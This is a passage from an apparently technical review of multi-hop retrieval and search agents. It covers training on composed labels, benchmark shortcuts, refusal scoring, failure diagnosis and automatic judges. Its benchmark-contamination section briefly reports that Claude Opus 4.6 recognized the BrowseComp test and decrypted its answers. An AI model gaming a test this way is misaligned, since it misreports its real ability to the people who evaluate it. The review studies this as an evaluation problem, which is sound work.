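|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 | 22.4 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 2B | 3 | 24.0 | 48.9 | 32.4 |
| 2B | 4 | 21.4 | 36.8 | 30.4 |
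| 9B | 2 | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| 9B | 3 | 39.2 | 55.7 | 50.3 |
| 9B | 4 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

Across the three model sizes, the trained models scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained on their own direct answers. After training, the 9-billion-parameter model was better at answering four-hop questions directly than the starting model was when given the sub-questions.

The labels do not have to be perfect. In the first round, only 45% of the 2-billion model's labels were correct, but just 29% of its direct answers were. The paper's analysis gives the condition. If *ε* is the share of labels with at least one wrong sub-answer and *ξ* is the share that would be wrong even with correct sub-answers, the share of wrong labels *ρ* satisfies:

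$$\rho \le \epsilon + \xi$$

Composed labels are guaranteed to beat direct ones when *ε* + *ξ* is smaller than the error rate of direct answers. Wrong sub-answers remove that guarantee if they push the sum above this rate, and longer chains have more steps where they can occur. When the 9-billion-parameter model produced a wrong two-hop label, the first error came at the final step 88% of the time. For wrong four-hop labels, the figure was 47%, so more than half went wrong earlier. The filter can't catch many of these errors because a wrong name taken from a distractor passage still appears in the passages.

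Training a model on its own answers can work poorly for multi-step problems if the model is weak at the individual steps. In a controlled task, small models learned to find routes through single rooms, then trained on longer routes made by joining their own answers. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% reached 19.4%.

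Composed labels can also help when a model never answers correctly and so earns no reward in reinforcement learning. On a task of applying five text operations in a row, reinforcement learning alone left accuracy at 0%. After brief training on composed labels, 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 19%. Questions with many hops could pose the same problem, although the paper did not test that.

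### What a prompt still has to specify

The middle column of the MuSiQue table shows that sub-questions can still help a 2026 model a great deal. But it overstates the benefit, because the dataset supplied the sub-questions, so the model did not have to write them, and because the direct prompt asked for only a name or short phrase, with no written reasoning. In the chemistry tests described earlier, an instruction to reason in writing produced most of the gain attributed to step-by-step search.

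When a model has to write its own sub-questions, the benefit is smaller and less reliable. In APEX-Searcher, prompting the 7-billion-parameter model to plan, without training it to do so, raised its score from 31.3 to 42.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA but lowered it from 35.1 to 33.5 on HotpotQA. The same prompt slightly lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average. In SubSearch, training a 3-billion-parameter model with a prompt that encouraged decomposition raised its HotpotQA score by less than two points, a relative gain of 5.2%. In the database study, splitting questions did not help GPT-4o.

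None of these experiments used a current frontier model, so it remains unclear whether instructing one to decompose questions still helps. The gain from reference sub-questions shrank as model size increased, which suggests that a frontier model would benefit less. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, the sub-questions added 28 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 27 for the 4-billion and 20 for the 9-billion. On four-hop questions, they added 15, 13 and 6. A sensible default is to let a frontier model choose its own sub-questions, and to keep a decomposition prompt only if it improves results on the builder's own questions with the same search budget.

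Other instructions matter more, because training on final answers can't teach the behavior they ask for. Under Search-R1's reward, admitting that the evidence is missing scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the reward. A builder who wants the model to report a missing hop has to tell it to. The builder also has to ask for a cited passage for each hop, since the reward covers only the answer. A frontier model's training may reward both behaviors, but the builder can't rely on that.

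The prompt and the surrounding program must also specify what the model can't infer from a question, such as which collection the tool searches, how many searches the model may make and what form the answer should take. The model can run several searches at once only if the interface allows it. Search-R1's format sends one query at a time, even for a comparison question. SubSearch's prompt allows the model to put up to three sub-questions in one search, but only if they are independent.

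## Testing a system and finding the step that failed

Like Search-R1's reward, a benchmark that checks only the final answer scores a lucky guess as highly as an answer based on the right searches. The system may get the right answer from memory, a single passage, or a shortcut that the benchmark's makers missed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* points out that final scores also don't show how often the system searched, when it stopped, or which steps it needed.

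### Right answers without the hops

Answering from memory is the easiest of these to detect, because a tester can switch off the search tool and ask the question again, as Yao and colleagues did with PaLM.

A single passage can be enough to answer a multi-hop question when only one thing in it fits. For example, if the question asks for a year and the most relevant paragraph contains only one, a system can answer without identifying the bridge entity. In 2019, Sewon Min and colleagues trained a model that read each of HotpotQA's ten supplied paragraphs separately. It reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop systems of the time. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs could answer over 80% of the questions.

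Some questions also need fewer searches than their label suggests. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new benchmark, partly because older ones usually supply only final questions and answers, which makes it hard to find the step where an agent fails. The paper examines a HotpotQA question about which White House chief of staff, born in 1950, took up the role when Elaine Duke became Secretary of Homeland Security. A model planned three searches. The first, for Duke's start date, returned a sentence that also named John F. Kelly as the new chief of staff, so the model stopped and answered correctly. Stopping was sensible, but the correct answer is not evidence that the model can follow a multi-hop chain.

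*Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 HotpotQA questions with the paragraphs supplied, and found that deeper search loops produced no measurable improvement. This could be due to either the system or the dataset, since a deeper loop can't help with a question that one search answers.

MuSiQue tried to block such shortcuts by discarding pairs of questions that models could answer with the bridge entity masked. A single-hop model scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier datasets. The dataset also includes unanswerable versions of its questions, with the evidence for one hop removed. If a system still gives the original answer, it got there without that evidence. But the filter used models from 2021, so it can't remove answers that newer models have since memorized. Anyone using MuSiQue now should still run the model under test without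 search to check for memorized answers.

Searching the live web adds another risk, because a model may find the benchmark's answers online. BrowseComp tests whether models can find hard-to-locate information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how BrowseComp's answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp-Plus, a later version, uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, so testers can change either the retriever or the agent while keeping the other the same.

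### Questions that give away the path

The wording of a question can do part of the work even when every hop is necessary. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, distinguish two kinds of hint. Here are three ways to ask for Graham Cornes, the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes:

| Hint | Question | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| The path | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Follow the relations in the order given |
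| A description of the answer | Which radio presenter at 5AA is a former footballer at least 20 years older than his wife, a 2007 Labor candidate? | Find someone who meets every condition |
| None | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Work out which connections lead to the answer |

The Lost Gravity question is of the first kind, since the word "manufactured" indicates that the system should look up the manufacturer to find the country. Song and colleagues put HotpotQA in the first group and BrowseComp in the second.

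Removing the hints from a question doesn't guarantee that it is multi-hop, because one page might state who Kane's father is. The WebDetective benchmark therefore uses a controlled copy of Wikipedia with names masked along a chosen path, so that the agent can discover each name only after visiting the page before it. Kane's page leads to his brother Chad, Chad's page to his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's page to her husband Graham.

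To find such paths, Song and colleagues started with ordinary single-hop questions, removed the direct link between the two Wikipedia pages, and searched for the next shortest hyperlink path between them. They kept a question only if a large Qwen model failed to answer it from memory, answered it when given all the linking sentences, and failed again when any one sentence was missing. People then reviewed about 450 of the remaining questions and kept 200.

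The masking makes the hops necessary but also makes the task unusual. Few users would look for someone's father through a brother's stepmother, and that route works only if the brothers have the same father. WebDetective is a good test of how a system explores when the obvious source is missing, but it doesn't test whether the system can split a complicated question, which is what most methods in this field are designed to do.

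### Scoring search, synthesis and refusal separately

WebDetective first checks whether the model had every fact on the reasoning path. A fact counts if the agent visited the page containing it, or if the model can supply it from memory when asked directly, as in "Kane Cornes has brother ___". An agent that followed a different path also passes if a language model can answer the question from the pages the agent visited.

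Let *S* be the questions for which the model had enough knowledge and *I* the rest. Let *A* be the questions it tried to answer, *A<sub>c</sub>* those it got right, and *N* those it declined. Song and colleagues calculate one F1 score for using knowledge and another for refusing when knowledge is missing. Written out, these are:

$$F_1^{\text{use}} = \frac{2\,|A_c \cap S|}{|S| + |A|}, \qquad F_1^{\text{refuse}} = \frac{2\,|N \cap I|}{|I| + |N|}$$

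They tested 25 models from 2025, allowing each up to 40 tool calls per question. The table shows five of them, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Had enough knowledge | Use (F1) | Refusal (F1) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5 |
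| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 got the same number of questions right, but Grok-4 was much better at declining to answer when it lacked a fact. Qwen3-235B had enough knowledge almost as often as Grok-4 but answered less than half as many questions correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that combining facts, rather than finding them, is the main bottleneck.

The counts behind o3-Pro's scores make that conclusion less certain. Working backward from the published percentages gives:

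| o3-Pro | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had enough knowledge | 83 | 56 | 3 | 142 |
| Lacked at least one fact | 29 | 26 | 3 | 58 |

o3-Pro was right 58% of the time when the check found enough knowledge and 50% of the time when it didn't. If the check measured what the model needed, the gap should be much larger. For 14 of the 29 right answers in the second row, o3-Pro used no more hops than the reference path, and Song and colleagues count these as efficient combinations of search and memory. The first row is also a problem because it includes facts that a model can recall only when asked directly, so a wrong answer there may mean that the model didn't think of a fact rather than that it failed to combine it with others.

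The counts also make the low refusal score harder to judge. Declining all 58 questions in the second row would have avoided 26 wrong answers but lost 29 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Another test separates two reasons a model can fail despite having enough knowledge to answer. Song and colleagues gave each model only the useful evidence it had found, without the rest of its search record. If the model still failed, they called this *forgetting*, because it could supply the missing facts when asked directly but didn't use them here. If it now succeeded, clutter in the search record had caused the original failure. Forgetting was more common on average across all models. But among the five with the most right answers, clutter was at least as common, and GPT-5's rates were 32.9% for clutter and 17.7% for forgetting. Strong models may therefore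 gain more from a cleaner context, which fits the improvement that D²Plan got from its Purifier.

Separate scores can also distinguish models with similar overall accuracy. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon et al., 2026) tested models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific citation networks, with fixed limits on tokens, turns and tool calls. It scored retrieval, synthesis, tool calls and resource management separately. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 finished within one point of each other in accuracy, but Opus retrieved more of the evidence and Sonnet was better at combining it. A developer whose system already has a strong retriever might therefore prefer Sonnet.

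### Whether the number of steps fits the question

AgenticRAGTracer keeps the shorter versions of each long question. One chain starts with what type of church stood in Amherst, Victoria, by 1857 (Wesleyan). The two-hop version asks for the theological perspective associated with that type of church (Arminianism), the three-hop version asks for the Dutch theologian behind it (Jacobus Arminius), and the four-hop version asks where he gave his sermons on the Epistle to the Romans (Amsterdam). If a system answers the three-hop version but not the four-hop one, the tester can start by checking the step that was added.

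Language models wrote most of the benchmark's 1,305 questions, and people checked them all. You et al. ran 13 models in a ReAct loop and counted their steps. The table covers the 84 four-hop chains. An automatic judge decided which answers were right.

| Model | Right answers | Average steps when right | Average steps when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 4.48 | 8.25 |
| o4-mini | 34.5% | 4.72 | 7.78 |
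| Grok-4 | 31.0% | 4.69 | 6.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.5% | 4.13 | 2.96 |
| Search-R1 | 7.1% | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.1% | 4.17 | 2.76 |

Every model took a little over four steps when it answered correctly. When the strongest models failed, they usually searched for much longer, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-32B tended to stop too soon. The two groups need different fixes, since a stricter step limit would save GPT-5 some wasted searches but wouldn't help DeepSeek-R1.

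The step count is more useful as a sign of failure than as a number to optimize. A system that can't find a fact will search more, so the extra steps may be a result of the failure, not its cause. Averages can also hide variation, since Search-R1's average of 4.50 steps could combine very short runs with very long ones. DeepSeek-R1's average for right answers comes from only six questions.

You et al. trace the vast majority of failures to bad decomposition. In their example, the question describes a college football kicker by a 27-yard field goal and then asks about the team he faced in his "sixth career game-winner". The model put both descriptions into its first search and invented a sub-question about the first professional team he faced, so the rest of the plan followed the wrong team. Nahid and Rafiei traced only 8% of failures to decomposition. The questions may account for part of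 the difference, because a model that extends a question one fact at a time can produce sentences that are hard for anyone to parse.

### Questions with several right answers

A system can also answer every hop correctly and still be marked wrong. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on Warner Bros. and on Columbia, so the answer could be Warner Music Group or Sony Music Entertainment, but the dataset accepts only Warner. Multi-hop questions are especially prone to this problem because any hop with two valid answers can lead to a different final answer.

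Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, looked for such questions automatically. They ran search models repeatedly on the same question, collected the answers that differed from the reference, and had four language models judge whether the evidence supported each one. They found valid alternatives for 19.7% of MuSiQue's evaluation questions, 11.1% of HotpotQA's, 8.6% of 2WikiMultihopQA's and 8% of Bamboogle's. When they used the same checks to build training data, they accepted an alternative only if at least three of the four models supported it, and human reviewers agreed with 96 of the 100 accepted answers they checked.

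These shares are probably too low, because the method can find only alternatives that one of the search models produced. Even at these shares, if a system answers half of the ambiguous MuSiQue questions with a valid alternative, exact match understates its accuracy by about ten points, which is larger than many of the gaps between published methods.

Zhang and colleagues score sets of answers with *AnsF1*, which applies F1 to whole answers instead of words. Suppose the reference answers are Warner and Sony. A system scores 2/3 if it gives only Warner, 1 if it gives both, and 0.8 if it gives both and a wrong third answer.

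They then trained one 7-billion-parameter model with the alternative answers and another on the same questions with single answers. Across the four multi-hop datasets, the first averaged 48.4 AnsF1 and the second 44.4. Some of this gain could come from hedging. If a question has one reference answer and a model finds two answers equally likely, picking one earns 0.5 on average, while giving both always earns 2/3. AnsF1 doesn't show whether a model recognized that a question was ambiguous or was just unsure of the answer. A tester who allows several answers should therefore require evidence for each.

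### Four runs of the same questions

To find out which part of a system fails, a tester can run the same questions under four conditions:

1. **No retrieval.** The model answers from memory.
2. **The system's own retrieval.** This is the system as users would meet it.
3. **Gold passages.** The model receives the passages that support the correct answer and does not search.
4. **Gold sub-answers.** The model receives the gold passages and also the reference sub-questions with their correct answers.

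MuSiQue includes the sub-questions and marked passages that the last two conditions need. For a private collection, someone has to write the sub-questions and mark the passages, which is feasible for 100 questions. The model, the prompt's instructions and the scoring should stay the same across all conditions.

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 questions, the system gets 30 right with no retrieval, 58 with its own retrieval, 78 with gold passages and 93 with gold sub-answers. It is tempting to subtract one total from the next and conclude that retrieval causes 20 of the 42 errors. But some answers get worse from one condition to the next, so the tester has to follow each question separately:

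| The 42 wrong answers | Number | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Become right with gold passages | 24 | The queries, the retriever or an early stop |
| Become right only with gold sub-answers | 12 | Misreading a passage or failing to connect two |
| Stay wrong | 6 | The final step, the form of the answer or a faulty reference |

Retrieval accounts for 24 errors rather than 20, because the system answered four questions correctly with its own retrieval but incorrectly with gold passages. Perhaps its own search had found clearer passages than the ones the dataset marked.

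Suppose 26 of the 58 questions the system answered correctly with retrieval were also among the 30 it answered correctly from memory in the no-retrieval run. Only the other 32 are evidence that searching helped. The system got the remaining four of the 30 wrong once it searched, probably because the retrieved passages misled it.

The table's categories overlap because replacing the retrieved passages with gold passages both supplies missing evidence and removes distractors. If this fixes an error, the retriever may still have found the right passage, and the model may have overlooked it among the others. The tester can check by adding the gold passages to the system's own search results instead of replacing those results. If the error remains, distractors are the more likely cause.

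A question can also fail at two steps. If the search misses the second hop and the model would misread the fourth anyway, gold passages alone don't correct the answer, so the error is counted in the second row even though retrieval failed too. Fixing only the model's reading will therefore gain fewer than 12 answers. Fixing retrieval will gain fewer than 24 if the new passages come with new distractors.

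Small changes in the prompt can also distort the comparison. In the chemistry tests described earlier, GPT-4o did far better with gold passages when it was also told to reason in writing. A tester who hadn't tried that instruction would have attributed the weaker result to the model's ability to combine facts, when it was largely an effect of the prompt.

The fourth condition needs care with chain questions. The last sub-answer is also the final answer, so a correct response shows only that the model can copy what it was given. To test the last hop, the tester can supply the earlier sub-answers and withhold the last one. In comparison questions, the model still has to compare the two values, so supplying all the sub-answers is a fair test.

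The same system can answer the same question differently on two runs, so the tester should repeat each condition several times. The tester should also treat small categories with caution, because with a different sample of 100 questions, the first row could easily have had 16 or 33 errors instead of 24.

### What to record at each hop

The four runs identify the part of the system that needs attention, and a record of each hop helps to find the exact step. Here is an invented record of a failed attempt at the Lost Gravity question:

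| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | Who manufactured Lost Gravity? | What country is Mack Rides from? |
| Query sent | Lost Gravity manufacturer | Lost Gravity country |
| Gold passage returned | Yes | No |
| Sub-answer | Mack Rides | The Netherlands |
| Passage cited | Lost Gravity | Lost Gravity |
| Reason for the next move | Country still missing | Answer found |

The decomposition is correct, and the retriever returned a reasonable result for the query it received. The error is in the query for hop 2, which left out the company's name. If the developer had seen only the sub-questions and the final answer, they might have replaced the retriever unnecessarily.

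The record should include the retrieved passages, since a web page may change, and note whether they state the needed fact. In the fact-grounding study of MuSiQue, the system sometimes retrieved the gold passage without getting that fact from it. The developer also needs a copy of everything in the model's context when it wrote the final answer, because some systems discard earlier passages. The number of passages requested per search can matter too. A study by You and colleagues found that GPT-4o requested fewer than two per search on average, compared with three to five for GPT-5. They think this helps explain GPT-4o's poor results, although the two models differ in many other ways.

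*SoK* (2026) proposes the *progress rate*, the number of successful reasoning steps divided by the total number of steps. In the failed attempt above, it is 1/2. It helps developers spot repeated searches, provided they decide beforehand what counts as success, such as finding a new gold passage or a correct sub-answer.

A step that looks wrong in the record may not have caused the wrong answer. The system that assumed the wrong birthplace for Jeanne Flanagan still named the right Yale newspaper. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) argues that inspection alone can't establish the cause, so it plants a fault at a known hop and observes the run. A developer can likewise test a suspected step by correcting it and rerunning everything after it. If replacing the query "Lost Gravity country" with "Mack Rides country" leads to "Germany", the original query was the cause. To test a diagnostic tool,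 the developer can plant errors in successful runs and count how often the tool finds the right hop.

### Checking an automatic judge against people

Exact match is too strict for many answers, so most recent tests use a language model as the judge. The scoring method can change the result considerably. On AgenticRAGTracer's four-hop chains, GPT-5 scored 22.6% by exact match and 39.3% by the judge.

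To check a judge, people should grade a random sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge rejected. The 96% agreement in the *A²Search* study covers only accepted answers, so it doesn't show how many valid ones the judges turned down. If *a* is the share of answers the judge accepts, *p* the share of accepted answers that people find right, and *m* the share of rejected answers that people find right, the corrected accuracy is:

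$$a\,p + (1-a)\,m$$

Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 answers. People check 100 of the accepted answers and find 95 right, then check 100 of the rejected ones and find 10 right. The corrected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 61%. The judge's 60% is close only because the wrong answers it accepted nearly cancel out the right answers it rejected, which might not happen with another system.

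Small samples can miss serious problems. You et al. compared their judge with people and two stronger models on 20 answers from each of six groups of questions, and found near-perfect agreement. But a judge that errs 10% of the time would still get all 20 right in about 12% of such samples. The check should also cover each of the four conditions separately. If the judge is more lenient toward long answers, and gold passages lead to longer ones, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of better retrieval.

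Human annotators also disagree. When three of them decided which AgenticRAGTracer questions to keep, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. At least two people should grade each sampled answer, and the questions they disagree on are often ambiguous.

### Where the best systems stand in late 2026

The leading developers now report scores around or above 90% on BrowseComp. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a table reproduced by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 93.3% with several agents working together, according to the developer site Agentpedia. It scored 88.0% with a single agent, according to R&D World (2026), which compiled its figures from the developers' documents.

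The five-point gap between one agent and several is larger than the gap between the companies, so these scores do not establish which model searches best. The leaked answers also make small differences between the top scores hard to interpret. Still, the results leave little doubt that current models can carry out long searches for something that meets a list of conditions. WebDetective's best score of 56% comes from a 2025 model, so it does not show how well current models search without hints.

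Most recent scores on the older multi-hop datasets come from research papers that use smaller open models. On MuSiQue, for example, HyperProve scored 71.6% with a 20-billion-parameter model, as graded by an automatic judge, while the 7-billion-parameter *A²Search* model had an AnsF1 of 30.1. Differences in the scoring, the model and the collection searched all contribute to that gap. Almost a fifth of MuSiQue's questions have valid alternative answers, so even a perfect system would score below 100% by exact match.
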